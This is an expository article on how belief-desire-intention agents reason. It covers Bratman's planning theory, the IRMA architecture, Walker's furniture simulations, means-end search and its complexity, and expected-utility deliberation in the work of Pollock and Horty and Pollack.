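# Means-end reasoning, deliberation and act-effect inference in belief-desire-intention agents

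## How an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions decides what to do

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program or robot that separately represents what it takes to be true, what it would like and what it has settled on doing, and uses all three to decide how to act. The design comes from a theory of human planning that the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. To decide what to do, the agent has to find possible courses of action (means-end reasoning), choose among them (deliberation) and work out what the chosen action will change (act-effect inference).

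### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers distinguish theoretical reasoning, which settles what to believe and ends in changed beliefs, from practical reasoning, which settles what to do and ends in changed intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* draws this distinction and describes a dispute about where practical reasoning ends. On the narrowest view, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and forming the intention is a separate step outside reasoning. On a broader view it ends in the intention itself, and on the broadest it ends in the action. BDI designs fit the middle view because the reasoning stops at an intention and execution comes afterwards.

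Beliefs and intentions also differ in how an agent should respond when they don't match the world. If someone believes that there is milk in the fridge and finds none, she should give up the belief. If she intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that she hasn't yet gone, that is no reason to give up the intention; when Wednesday comes, she goes. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A program has to distinguish the two, because a mismatch with the world should make it delete a belief but act on an intention.

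Desires resemble intentions in this respect, and an older tradition in philosophy held that an intention is just a suitable pairing of a desire with a belief. On this view, a man's intention to signal for a cab by raising his arm is just his desire to signal and his belief that raising his arm will do it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gave a case that tells against this reduction. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. Intentions, unlike desires, must meet what Bratman calls strong consistency, which means that it must be possible to carry out all of them together in a world where the agent's beliefs are true.

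An intention also settles what the agent will do. The lecture slides *Practical Reasoning Agents*, which accompany a textbook on multiagent systems, quote a later passage in which Bratman calls his desire to play basketball "merely a potential influencer" of what he will do that afternoon. That desire has to compete with his others. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon arrives he plays.

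### Why a limited agent needs intentions

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gave two reasons why people plan ahead, though an agent could in principle wait until the moment of action and pick whatever looks best. First, deliberation takes time and other resources, which limits how much people can do on the spot, and deciding in advance lets earlier thinking guide later action. Second, people have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, and a settled plan gives them a basis for doing so.

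Bratman gives the example of his flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. His plan is partial because it fixes the flight but not how he will get from the hotel to the airport. He can leave that open for a while, but the plan will fail unless he settles it in time. Bratman calls this demand means-end coherence. He can think of an afternoon limousine, a cab and a bus. He has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine before he has compared its price or comfort with anything else. He then chooses between the cab and the bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His two earlier intentions have saved him a good deal of deliberation, since the planned flight gave him a specific problem to solve and the planned meeting left him fewer options to compare.

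Plans would not save effort if an agent reconsidered his Sunday flight every hour, so they have to be fairly stable. For Bratman, an agent leaves an intention alone by default, even when he learns some kinds of new information. But if the agent comes to believe that he cannot fly on Sunday, he has to think again.

Critics have asked where these demands get their authority. If an intention counted as one more reason for acting, a foolish decision could help justify itself, because having made it would count in its favour. Bratman (1987) avoids this by denying that intentions add reasons of that sort. He defends the demands on the grounds that agents who respect them get more of what they rationally want in the long run. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out a difficulty with this defence. A habit that is worth having in general can still give the wrong answer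 in a particular case, and an agent who sees this happening seems to need some further reason to stick to the plan.

Bratman later argued that people who plan care about governing their own lives, and that planning is part of how they do so. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, doubts that people care about self-governance as much as the argument requires, since they have children, take jobs under capricious employers, and rearrange lunch by phone from minute to minute.

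The objection has less force against a machine's designer, who chooses a policy for the agent's whole working life and can reasonably judge it by its average results, including its failures. Bratman suggested something similar when he conjectured that a theory for AI architectures might do better without the limits he set for people, for whom he thought the long-run value of a habit could justify sticking to a plan only to a certain extent.

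### Two research fields and a moving world

In 1988 Bratman, with Israel and Pollack of SRI International, a research institute in California, turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* begins with a gap between two fields that each studied half of rational action.

AI planning researchers had become good at means-end reasoning, writing programs that search through possible actions for a sequence that reaches a given goal. Decision theorists asked how an agent should choose among competing alternatives. They answered that it should take the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. But they treated the list of alternatives as given, and means-end reasoning is needed to work out what the agent could do and what each course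 would involve.

A rational agent needs both abilities and a way to pass results between them. It also needs to cope with time, which neither field had properly considered. Computing expected utilities is slow, and the longer an agent spends on it, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the computation's assumptions. The planning programs had the same weakness. A typical one built its whole plan before acting and assumed that the starting conditions would hold until it had finished. Some programs did monitor their own execution and replan when something unexpected happened, but even these assumed that the world would not change while they replanned. Bratman and colleagues acknowledged that a few recent systems acted in real time in restricted settings, but they thought a general account of how an agent can keep its thinking short enough to be useful was still missing.

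They proposed letting the agent's existing plans do this, as the Sunday flight and the old friend did for Bratman.

### IRMA: from a proposal to an intention

The resulting design is called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). Bratman and colleagues present it as a block diagram and argue for it. They specify what each part has to do but leave most of the algorithms to the implementer.

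The diagram has four stores of information, which hold beliefs, desires, recipes and intentions. The recipes, kept in the plan library, describe which actions produce which effects under which conditions. The intentions are organised into plans. The plan library and the store of intentions are easy to confuse because people use the word "plan" for the contents of both. An agent can know a recipe for a dish without intending to cook it. It has a plan in Bratman's sense only when it adopts a recipe and so commits to following it.

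Four processes work on these stores. Suppose an agent has decided to read a certain book today but doesn't own a copy, so her plan has a gap. The *means-end reasoner* proposes two ways to fill it, borrowing the book from the library and buying it at the bookstore. It can propose options at any time, but it must do so when the gap would otherwise make the plan fail.

Options can also come from the *opportunity analyzer*, which responds to changes in the agent's surroundings. For example, a friend might mention that he has a copy and is at home for the next hour. Some of these options, such as an unexpected chance to satisfy a desire or a way to avoid a sudden threat, serve no plan the agent already has.

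All the proposals then go to the *filtering process*. Its main part is the compatibility filter, a quick check that removes options that conflict with what the agent already intends. Suppose that she plans to be in a meeting for the next hour. The filter removes the visit to the friend, so she spends no time comparing it with other options. The bookstore and the library don't conflict with her intentions, so both remain. A second part, the filter override, can bring back a conflicting option and reopen the old intention when circumstances warrant it.

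In the *deliberation process*, she then weighs the remaining options in light of her beliefs and desires. For example, the library might be free, while the bookstore is on her way home. If she chooses the bookstore, buying the book there changes from an option to an intention and becomes part of her larger plan to read the book.

The new intention is also partial. She still has to choose a route and a way to pay, so the means-end reasoner has more to work on. Her other plans continue to limit the options. If she also intends to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't pay for the book in cash, but she can still buy it with a card. Leaving details open until they matter also saves wasted planning, because the agent doesn't know how the world will change in the meantime, and much of what she might work out in the morning would be useless by the afternoon.

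Bratman and colleagues mention that an agent's intentions also change what she believes about the future, and that she uses those beliefs in later decisions. For example, someone who plans to attend a meeting can reason about the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. But Bratman and colleagues concentrate on how intentions prompt means-end reasoning and constrain options, and none of their four processes is responsible for act-effect inference, which is drawing conclusions about the future from intentions.

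### Three steps and a green rug

Marilyn Walker, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, made act-effect inference a separate step in the 1990s. For *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, she built simulated agents on a modified version of IRMA and had them talk in pairs until they agreed on how to furnish a two-room house. Each agent starts with twelve pieces of furniture, each worth between 10 and 56 points. The agents have a single desire, to maximise utility, and a limited working memory, so they can reason from only part of what they have stored.

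Without the conversation, the example is very small. An agent intends to furnish the study. It has a green rug, and knows that the rug is worth 56 points. It decides to put the rug in the study, and so it no longer has the rug to place anywhere else. That one decision contains all three steps:

- **Means-end reasoning** is finding actions or subplans that would achieve an end. It yields *options*, courses of action that the agent is considering and has not yet adopted.
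- **Deliberation** is weighing options against one another and adopting one as an intention. A reason for adopting an option, such as a belief about its value, is a *warrant*.
- **Act-effect inference** is inferring how the world will differ, or now differs, because of an action.

Walker says that each step in the simplest version of her task needs just one premise. She marks variables with a question mark and calls the two agents who have to agree A and B.

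| Step | Premise | The premise for the green rug | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | (has ?agent ?item) | The agent has the green rug | Putting the rug in the study is an option |
| Deliberation | (score ?item ?score) | The green rug is worth 56 points | The agent adopts the option as an intention |
| Act-effect inference | (intend A B ?option) | The agents intend to put the rug in the study | The rug is no longer available |

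The count of one includes only the particular fact the agent has to recall. General knowledge, such as the fact that furnishing a room means putting furniture in it, is stored in the plan library. An agent that compares the rug with a lamp also needs a score for each.

The last conclusion in the table cancels the first premise, "the agent has the green rug." Once the agent has decided on the rug, its next round of means-end reasoning has to exclude it from the available furniture. An agent that skipped this inference could go on to propose the same rug for the living room. In one of Walker's dialogues, an agent states this conclusion to its partner: "And we no longer have green rug."

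Walker's agents store the effects of an action as soon as they accept the proposal to do it, before anyone has acted. This makes sense only if they can count on the intention to last, which is another reason for wanting intentions to be stable. Act-effect inference ends in a belief rather than a further intention, so by that test it is theoretical reasoning, though practical reasoning depends on it. In the textbook slides' example, a patient may intend to go to the dentist and expect that it will hurt, without intending to be hurt. Similarly, an agent that puts its rug in the study doesn't intend to be short of rugs.

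In IRMA and in Walker's simulations, means-end reasoning supplies the options and deliberation chooses among them. In the slides *Practical Reasoning Agents*, deliberation comes first and decides which state of affairs to bring about, and means-end reasoning then finds a plan for it. These accounts differ mostly in where they start in a cycle. An agent deliberates about an end, looks for means to it, deliberates about the means, and may then have to look for means to those. The vocabulary can mislead, because the slides also use "filter" for the choice among competing options, whereas in IRMA deliberation makes that choice.

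Deliberation is also the only step that an agent can sometimes carry out when the premise is missing. Walker points out that an agent that knows of only one option can accept it without knowing its value, on the assumption that doing anything is better than doing nothing. For example, an agent can decide to use its only rug even if it has forgotten the rug's value, but if it has forgotten that it owns the rug, it has no option to accept.

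## Means-end reasoning: how options are generated

A program can do means-end reasoning by searching backwards from an intended end through the actions that could bring it about, or by looking up a ready-made recipe in a plan library. Bratman and colleagues leave the method open in IRMA. They list means-end analysis among the design problems that IRMA shares with many other architectures.

Either method requires three premises: the end, knowledge of what would achieve it, and facts about what the agent has available. Walker counts one premise because the count includes only what is available, such as the green rug.

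### Searching backwards from the end

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early program that searched in this way. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version of the program, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had been developing since 1957. In its method, means-ends analysis, GPS compares its current situation with its goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't apply the operator yet, it sets a new goal of making the operator applicable and repeats these steps. In one sample problem, GPS has to turn the logical formula "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The formulas differ in the order of their parts and in one connective, and logic has rules for changing each.

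The core of GPS is a general method that contains no knowledge of logic or any other subject. For each kind of problem, a programmer must supply the operators, routines for detecting differences, and a "table of connections" that links each difference to the operators that might reduce it. In Newell's version, the core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the material for logic another 2,100.

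Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, adapted this strategy for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. If the proof fails, it uses the unfinished part to identify what is missing, then looks for an operator whose effects would help to complete the proof. This operator may be the first step of the final plan, the last, or one in between. Nilsson and Fikes rejected the simpler method of trying every possible action in each successive situation until the goal was reached, because a robot might have many actions available at each point and the number of situations to examine would become impractically large.

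Later planners often use a purely backward method called goal regression. The philosopher John Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, builds it on conditionals of the form (A/C) ➤ G, which means that doing action A in circumstances C will achieve goal G. To find a plan for G, the agent can use three rules:

1. If G is already true, propose a plan with no steps.
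2. Find a conditional (A/C) ➤ G, find a plan for C, and add A to the end of it.
3. If G has several parts, find a plan for each part and combine the plans.

For example, striking a match will light a fire if the agent has a match and some tinder, so having both becomes the new goal. Pollock distinguishes proposing a plan from adopting it. The rules only propose plans, so they are a source of options.

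The book example from IRMA shows the rules at work. An agent intends to read a certain book today and needs a copy. She is at home with a bank card and proof of her address, but she has no library card. Suppose that she knows these operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the bookstore | At home | At the bookstore, no longer at home |
| Walk to the library | At home | At the library, no longer at home |
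| Buy the book | At the bookstore, has a bank card | Has the book |
| Register at the library | At the library, has proof of address | Has a library card |
| Borrow the book | At the library, has a library card | Has the book |

Two operators, buying and borrowing, end with her having the book. To buy it, she must be at the bookstore with a bank card. She already has the card, and she can walk to the bookstore, which requires only that she start from home. Her first option is to walk to the bookstore and buy the book. To borrow it, she must be at the library with a library card. She can get a card by registering, which requires her to be at the library with proof of her address. Her second option is to walk to the library, register and borrow the book.

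Combining plans can fail because one plan may undo something another depends on. In an example from Pollock's *Planning Agents*, Horatio is at the library and wants to know both Beethoven's birthday and the time. He can ask the librarian about Beethoven, and he can find out the time by going to a clock, but going to the clock takes him away from the library. Each plan works on its own, but they work together only if he asks the librarian first. OSCAR, Pollock's agent architecture, finds the two plans and puts them in that order.

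Conventional planners check for such conflicts before they propose a combined plan. OSCAR assumes there are none, proposes the plan, and withdraws or repairs it if it later finds a conflict. Pollock argues that an agent in a complicated world has to work this way because it can never be certain it has thought of every way one plan might interfere with another. If it waited for certainty, it could still be checking when it needed to act.

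Pollock makes a similar point about operators. Opening a can and putting the food in a bowl will usually feed a cat, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose, or is frightened by the dishwasher. Somebody using a conventional planner has to decide in advance which of these exceptions to write into the preconditions. Pollock objects that this would require knowing how the planning problem will come out. OSCAR can interrupt its planning to find out whatever the plan turns out to depend on, but this makes it about ten times slower than a comparable conventional planner.

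### How hard the search can get

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, worked out how difficult it is to determine whether any plan exists, even when the agent knows the starting situation completely and the effects of every action are certain.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible situations. If *n* facts can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The book example has seven such facts, which give 128 combinations, though many are impossible, such as being at home and at the library at once. A shortest plan never passes through the same situation twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, but that limit doubles with each added fact.

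A program can decide whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. It tries each possible situation as the halfway point and tests the two halves separately, splitting them again in the same way. It needs to store only a few situations at a time, though it may run for an extremely long time. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Bylander proved that planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

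He then looked for restrictions on the operators that would make planning easier. In the table below, a positive precondition requires a fact to be true and a negative one requires it to be false, while a positive effect makes a fact true and a negative one makes it false. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally assume that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones, but that no program can solve all cases of either in polynomial time.

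| Restriction on every operator | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions, all positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| At most one precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Any number of preconditions, at most one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, only positive effects | NP-complete |
| At most one precondition and one effect, which is positive | NP-complete |
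| Only positive preconditions, at most one effect | Polynomial time |
| At most one precondition, with a fixed limit on the number of goals | Polynomial time |
| No preconditions | Polynomial time |

The operators for getting a book satisfy the restriction in the second row, so even this simple style of description can express very hard problems. The book problem is easy only because it is so small. Of the three polynomial cases, Bylander thought that means-ends analysis could easily solve only the one without preconditions, where there are no subgoals to work backwards through.

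Finding a short plan can be harder than finding any plan. Suppose every operator has at most one precondition and one effect, both positive. A program can then decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, but deciding whether there is one with at most *k* steps is NP-complete. One action may serve several goals, and picking the smallest set of actions that achieves them all is difficult.

Bylander left open how hard planning is when operators have one effect and a fixed number of preconditions, which may be negative. He guessed that it was easier than planning in general, but Jonsson and colleagues showed in 2014 that two preconditions are enough to make it PSPACE-complete. The case of one precondition and one effect is still open, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). It is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems,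 but nobody has shown whether it is harder. One way to make progress is to find out how long the shortest plan can be. Edelkamp and colleagues proved by computer that with six facts it never needs more than 39 actions, although six facts allow 64 states and so could in principle require 63 actions. This result fits an earlier conjecture that plans in this case don't grow exponentially, but six facts are too few to settle it.

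These results all concern the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that planning programs still succeed in many domains, and reports Bylander's explanation that they rely on methods tailored to each domain. In block stacking, for example, an agent that needs any plan rather than the shortest can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up. If a person writes this method down as a recipe, the agent doesn't need to search.

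### Looking up a recipe

Suppose that the agent who wants the book has no planner, only a plan library with two recipes for getting a book:

- If you have a bank card, get to the bookstore and buy it.
- If you have a library card, get to the library and borrow it.

She finds both recipes under "getting a book" and checks their conditions. She has a bank card, so buying the book is an option. She has no library card, so she discards the other recipe. Getting to the bookstore is now an end itself, and she looks up a recipe for it when she needs one. BDI programming languages such as AgentSpeak work in much the same way.

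The premises are the same as before, except that the second now comes as a set of recipes. The searching agent knew what each action does and had to work out which ones to combine. In a recipe, somebody has already combined the actions, so the agent only has to compare a few conditions with her beliefs. If ten recipes match her end and each has three conditions, she needs at most thirty checks to find which recipes she can start on.

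Lookup is fast because it only checks whether the agent has a suitable recipe, which is an easier problem than Bylander's. His results apply to every kind of planner, including those that reuse solutions to past cases. When lookup finds no recipe, a plan may still exist. In the example, the agent could have registered at the library and borrowed the book. The search found this option, but lookup missed it because no recipe includes registration. If the bookstore were closed, an agent using only lookup would conclude that she had no way to get the book.

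A plan library also depends on its author's foresight. Each recipe can work in the conditions its author had in mind and still interfere with another, as Horatio's trip to the clock interfered with his question to the librarian. An agent that only looks up recipes may be unable to notice such interference beforehand.

An agent could combine the two methods, searching when no recipe fits and saving the plans it finds. Pollock observes that people deal with simple planning problems by adapting plans they remember, and he thinks a good planning agent should plan as little as possible. He hoped OSCAR could draw general conclusions about plans and store them for later use, but he hadn't yet tried it.

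### Options that begin with an opportunity

Search and lookup both start from an end the agent intends, so neither would lead her to pick up a banknote from the pavement unless she was already trying to get money. IRMA's opportunity analyzer covers such cases because it starts from a change in her surroundings. The reasoning then uses a desire as a premise instead of an intended end.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the opportunity analyzer with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a terminal with a blank screen and brings a new picture tube because she assumes the old one has burned out. When she arrives, she discovers that somebody has turned the contrast down, and the opportunity analyzer proposes turning it up. The example shows how a new belief can prompt an option, but Rosie already intended to fix the terminal, so a means-end reasoner that ran again with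 the new information could have proposed the same thing. Their earlier description, of options unconnected with any existing intention, gives a better reason for having a separate component.

A case from Pollock fits that description. A guest notices a dish of delicious-looking candy in someone else's house, and this gives him the goal of eating a piece. He then uses ordinary means-end reasoning to work out how to get one. He plans to accept a piece if his host offers and, if he knows his host well, he may also look fondly at the dish and say how good it looks.

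It is harder to say how a program should notice opportunities. A means-end reasoner can ignore everything unrelated to its current end, but any new belief might bear on any of the agent's desires. Bratman and colleagues list proposing options in response to change among the problems their design leaves unsolved.

### Necessary and sufficient means

However an option is generated, we can ask whether it follows from the premises. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright discussed this example in *Practical Inference* (1963): someone wants to make a hut habitable; unless he heats it, it will not become habitable; therefore he must heat it. Heating is a necessary means, and the inference is strict as long as "must" means "must, if he is to get what he wants." Further information can weaken the inference only by casting doubt on a premise.

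Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, consider the examples used in most philosophical accounts of practical inference too simple. They give the example of someone who wants to open a parcel. He could tear the cardboard, cut the tape with a knife or use scissors. Each method is sufficient but none is necessary, so wanting the parcel open doesn't imply that he must use the knife.

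Even if an agent can achieve his goal by an action, it doesn't follow that he should take that action. In the theory of action that van Berkel and colleagues develop, an agent can produce a result by an action if the result holds in every situation the action might lead to, and might not hold if he refrained. Cutting the tape with a knife can pass this test for opening a parcel even if the knife damages the contents in some of those situations.

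The philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic for sufficient means in *Practical Inference* (1966). Its rules are designed never to lead from a plan that satisfies the agent's purpose to one that doesn't, just as the rules of ordinary deduction are designed never to lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Kenny's rules reverse the direction of deduction, so an agent may infer a plan from a goal if the goal would follow from carrying out the plan. This is very permissive. If an agent's goal is to have a book, she may infer the plan of buying it, but also the plan of buying it and throwing away her phone. The second plan is bad only because she has other purposes, such as being able to make calls. Practical inference is therefore defeasible for Kenny, meaning that a conclusion can cease to be acceptable when the agent considers more of her purposes.

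Such an inference can also fail because it relies on a generalisation, which may not hold in the next case. The agent has to learn that knives open parcels, and van Berkel and colleagues concentrate on learning from personal experience. The agent recalls the occasions on which he used a knife, generalises from them and applies the result to the parcel in front of him.

This is a good reason for a BDI agent to treat the result of means-end reasoning as an option. "The knife would open it" is enough to make using the knife an option. The agent can consider the fragile contents, and everything else he cares about, when he filters the options and deliberates. Even a necessary means should start out as an option, because an agent who dislikes the only way of achieving an end can give up the end.

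### Intending a foolish end

That last possibility matters for the first premise, the intended end. Suppose a woman has foolishly decided to spend her savings on a leaking boat, and the only way to buy it is to transfer the money today. If her intention gave her a reason to make the transfer, her foolish decision would help justify itself. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection.

Bratman denies that intentions add reasons of this sort. In his 1987 book, he says that an intention instead provides a "framework reason", which helps determine which options are relevant and admissible. In IRMA, the means-end reasoner and the compatibility filter have this role. Because the woman intends to buy the boat, the means-end reasoner proposes the transfer as an option, and the filter removes a plan to spend the same money on a holiday. She still deliberates using only her beliefs and desires,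 which may weigh against the transfer.

The philosopher John Broome gives a different answer in *Normative Requirements* (1999). He agrees that something is wrong with a person who intends an end, believes that a certain means is necessary, and doesn't intend the means. But he argues that rationality requires the whole conditional of her: *if* she intends to buy the boat and believes that she must transfer the money to do so, *then* she intends to transfer it. She can satisfy this by intending the transfer or by giving up her plan to buy the boat. It doesn't follow that she ought to transfer the money, or even that she has a reason to.

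She could also satisfy the conditional in a third way, by ceasing to believe that the transfer is necessary. If she has good evidence that it is, this would be wishful thinking, so Broome's requirement needs support from separate requirements on belief. With that addition, it gives the better diagnosis of the boat case, because it explains what is wrong with intending the end and neglecting the means without implying that the woman should go ahead.

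Both replies assume that she can reconsider the boat, but a program may not be able to. If it treats its intended ends as fixed, it can satisfy Broome's conditional only by adopting the means. An agent that accepts its sole option without weighing it, as Walker's agents can, would transfer the money without comparing the boat with anything else.

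## Deliberation: how options are weighed

Deliberation starts with a set of options and ends in an intention. If the woman had deliberated before deciding on the transfer, she would have compared owning a leaking boat with keeping her savings. The premises of deliberation can be numbers, such as values and probabilities, or reasons for and against each option.

An agent that has calculated which option is best has gained only a belief, and it still has to adopt the option. The philosopher David Hitchcock points out in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* that a decision can be wise or foolish but not true or false. Someone can, without contradiction, say that he ought to invite his friends to dinner on Saturday and then decide not to.

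### Expected utility

To follow the decision theorists' rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility, an agent first lists the possible outcomes of each action so that exactly one of them must happen. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, writes the expected utility of an action like this:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O/A)

Here A is the action, O is each outcome in turn, U(O) is the outcome's utility, and prob(O/A) is its probability if the agent does A. EV is the expected value, also called expected utility.

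Suppose the agent who wants a book today values having it at 20 points. The bookstore charges the equivalent of 8 points and has a 90% chance of having the book in stock. The library is free but has only a 60% chance of having it on the shelf. She loses 1 point by walking to either.

| Option | Outcome | Utility | Probability | Utility × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the bookstore | Gets the book | 20 − 8 − 1 = 11 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
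| Try the bookstore | Comes back without it | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Try the library | Gets the book | 20 − 1 = 19 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| Try the library | Comes back without it | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The bookstore has an expected utility of 9.8 and the library 11, so she should try the library, although she is more likely to get the book at the bookstore. If the library's chance of having the book were below 54%, the bookstore would be the better choice.

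The options in the table are to *try* each place, because she doesn't know which of them has the book. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) holds that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure of, but that the options should be detailed enough to distinguish every available act from the others. He says these two demands often conflict.

The calculation requires her to know how much better each outcome is, not just which she prefers. If she knows only that she likes a free book better than a bought one, and a bought one better than none, she can't tell whether a 60% chance of the first beats a 90% chance of the second. In Pollock's theory, the numbers come from how much an agent likes whole situations. He thinks people can tell by introspection whether they prefer B to A more than they prefer D to C, and that enough such comparisons, with some assumptions about preference,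 would yield a numerical scale. Hitchcock finds it plausible that people have some feel for these quantities, but notes that they clearly don't consciously attach numbers to situations. A programmer can avoid the difficulty by giving the agent the numbers, as Walker did with her furniture.

The strength of a desire is a poor substitute for these values. Hitchcock describes someone who has to ration food or water to survive. That person may have a strong desire to eat or drink what is in front of them and only a weak desire to save it, although saving it has the greater expected value.

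Walker's agents don't need probabilities, because a rug they agree to put in the study is certain to earn its 56 points. In some of her experiments, she tests whether it helps when one agent reminds the other of a score.

Walker noted that an agent with only one option can sometimes accept it without knowing its value. This is safe in her task because every piece of furniture is worth at least 10 points, so placing any of them is better than placing none. Pollock is more cautious, saying that an agent with no other plans and only one new one in mind can still do nothing, and should compare the two. The woman with the boat needs to make this comparison, since her only option could leave her worse off than before.

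### How existing plans change an option's value

The trip for the book didn't affect any of the agent's other plans, but many options do. Martha Pollack, one of the designers of IRMA, studied such options with John Horty in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (2001). They consider an agent whose plans may be only partly worked out, and show that these plans can make a new option more or less desirable than it would be in isolation.

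They assume that the agent knows the option's benefit and has to find out its cost. The cost that matters is what the option adds to the cost of the plans she already has:

extra cost = cost of existing plans with the option − cost of existing plans without it

*Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (Pollack, 2001) illustrates this with an agent who is going to the airport tomorrow afternoon and hasn't yet chosen between a taxi and a shuttle van. Suppose the taxi costs $60 and the van $25, so the cheapest way to complete her plan costs $25. She could also attend one of two lunchtime meetings. The meeting at her office is worth $50 to her but will run late and make her miss the van. The other, at an airport hotel, is worth $45. If she had no flight to catch, the office meeting would cost her nothing, and the hotel meeting would cost $50 for the van there and back.

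| | Office meeting | Hotel meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $50 | $45 |
| Cost in isolation | $0 | $50 |
| **Net value in isolation** | **$50** | **−$5** |
| Cost of getting to the airport if she attends | $60 | $25 |
| Extra cost compared with her existing plan | $35 | $0 |
| **Net value given her existing plan** | **$15** | **$45** |

In isolation, the office meeting is clearly better, and the hotel meeting isn't worth the fare. Once she has a flight to catch, the hotel meeting is better by $30, because she is going to the airport anyway. She should still prefer the office meeting to no meeting, but only because its benefit is greater than the $35 difference between the taxi and the van.

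To fill in the lower half of the table, the agent has to work out how she would get to the airport after each meeting. This is means-end reasoning in the middle of deliberation, and it could take a long time if she had many plans. Horty and Pollack therefore developed an anytime algorithm, which gives an answer whenever the agent stops it, usually a better one the longer it has run. A rough answer may be enough. If she knows that the hotel meeting will add at most $30 to her costs, she can already tell that it is worth attending.

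### Why the best plan may not exist

The meeting example has two options and one existing plan. Pollock wanted a rule for agents with many plans at once, such as a robot exploring another planet, and he argued that choosing the option with the highest expected value would not work for them.

He first objects to choosing actions one at a time. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck designed to carry one ton. Both loads would fit at once, but they might damage the springs. Each delivery earns 100 points, each trip loses 10, and the risk to the springs is an expected loss of 30. Taking only the gold or only the silver is then worth 90, and taking both at once is worth 160, so an agent comparing these three actions would overload the truck. If it has time for two trips, it can take the gold on one and the silver on the other for a total of 180, but it can find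 this option only by comparing plans.

Many planning researchers already compared plans, using the same formula with "plan" in place of "action". Pollock thinks this fails as well, because plans can differ in scope. In his example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Suppose that delivering it to office 1 has an expected value of 10 and delivering it to office 2 has an expected value of 8, so office 1 seems the obvious choice. If recharging the robot's battery is worth 5, a longer plan to deliver the document to office 2 and then recharge is worth 13. This plan competes with the plan for office 1, since only one office needs a copy, and it has the higher value.

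The longer plan, delivering to office 1 and then recharging, is worth 15, but a plan that goes to office 2, recharges and does another useful job could be worth even more. Adding a step towards some other goal can nearly always produce a better competitor, so a robot that adopts a plan only when no competitor beats it will almost never adopt one.

Pollock argues that unrelated tasks can belong in the same plan, since delivering the gold and delivering the silver are unrelated and the right plan for the truck combines them. On this view, a plan can also combine delivering a document with recharging a battery, even though those tasks are unrelated. A more careful reply to Pollock would be to compare only plans that serve the same goals. This gives the right answer for both the truck and the robot, but it doesn't help an agent that has time for only one of two different goals, so a more general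 rule is still needed.

No agent could construct a plan that covered the rest of its life, though such plans would avoid the problem because nobody could extend them. If an agent distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰. For comparison, Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

People often find a good plan without considering most of the situations that could arise. In one of Pollock's puzzles, a table holds 300 blocks, and each block has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Pushing a button costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. Every block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only 10% of the time. The player has 300 chances to push a button and can pay $1 between pushes to see which blocks remain.

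The first push on any block succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so its expected gain is $53. A block that is still there after a push must be greasy, so the expected gain from pushing again is only $8. The best plan is therefore to push each button once and never pay to look. Everyone Pollock asked found this plan quickly, but none of the decision-theoretic planners he had surveyed could solve the problem, and most couldn't represent it.

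### Improving one overall plan

Pollock proposes that an agent should keep a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and look for changes that improve it. He calls this locally global planning. If M is the master plan, C is a change to it and MΔC is the master plan after the change, then the marginal expected value of the change is:

MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

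Making the change is rational if this number is positive. A change can add plans, delete them or both. For example, if a robot truck plans to buy fuel at one station and then discovers a cheaper one, it has to add the new plan and delete the old one, since it can fill its tank only once. The agent with the gold and silver can replace its plan for one overloaded trip with plans for two trips.

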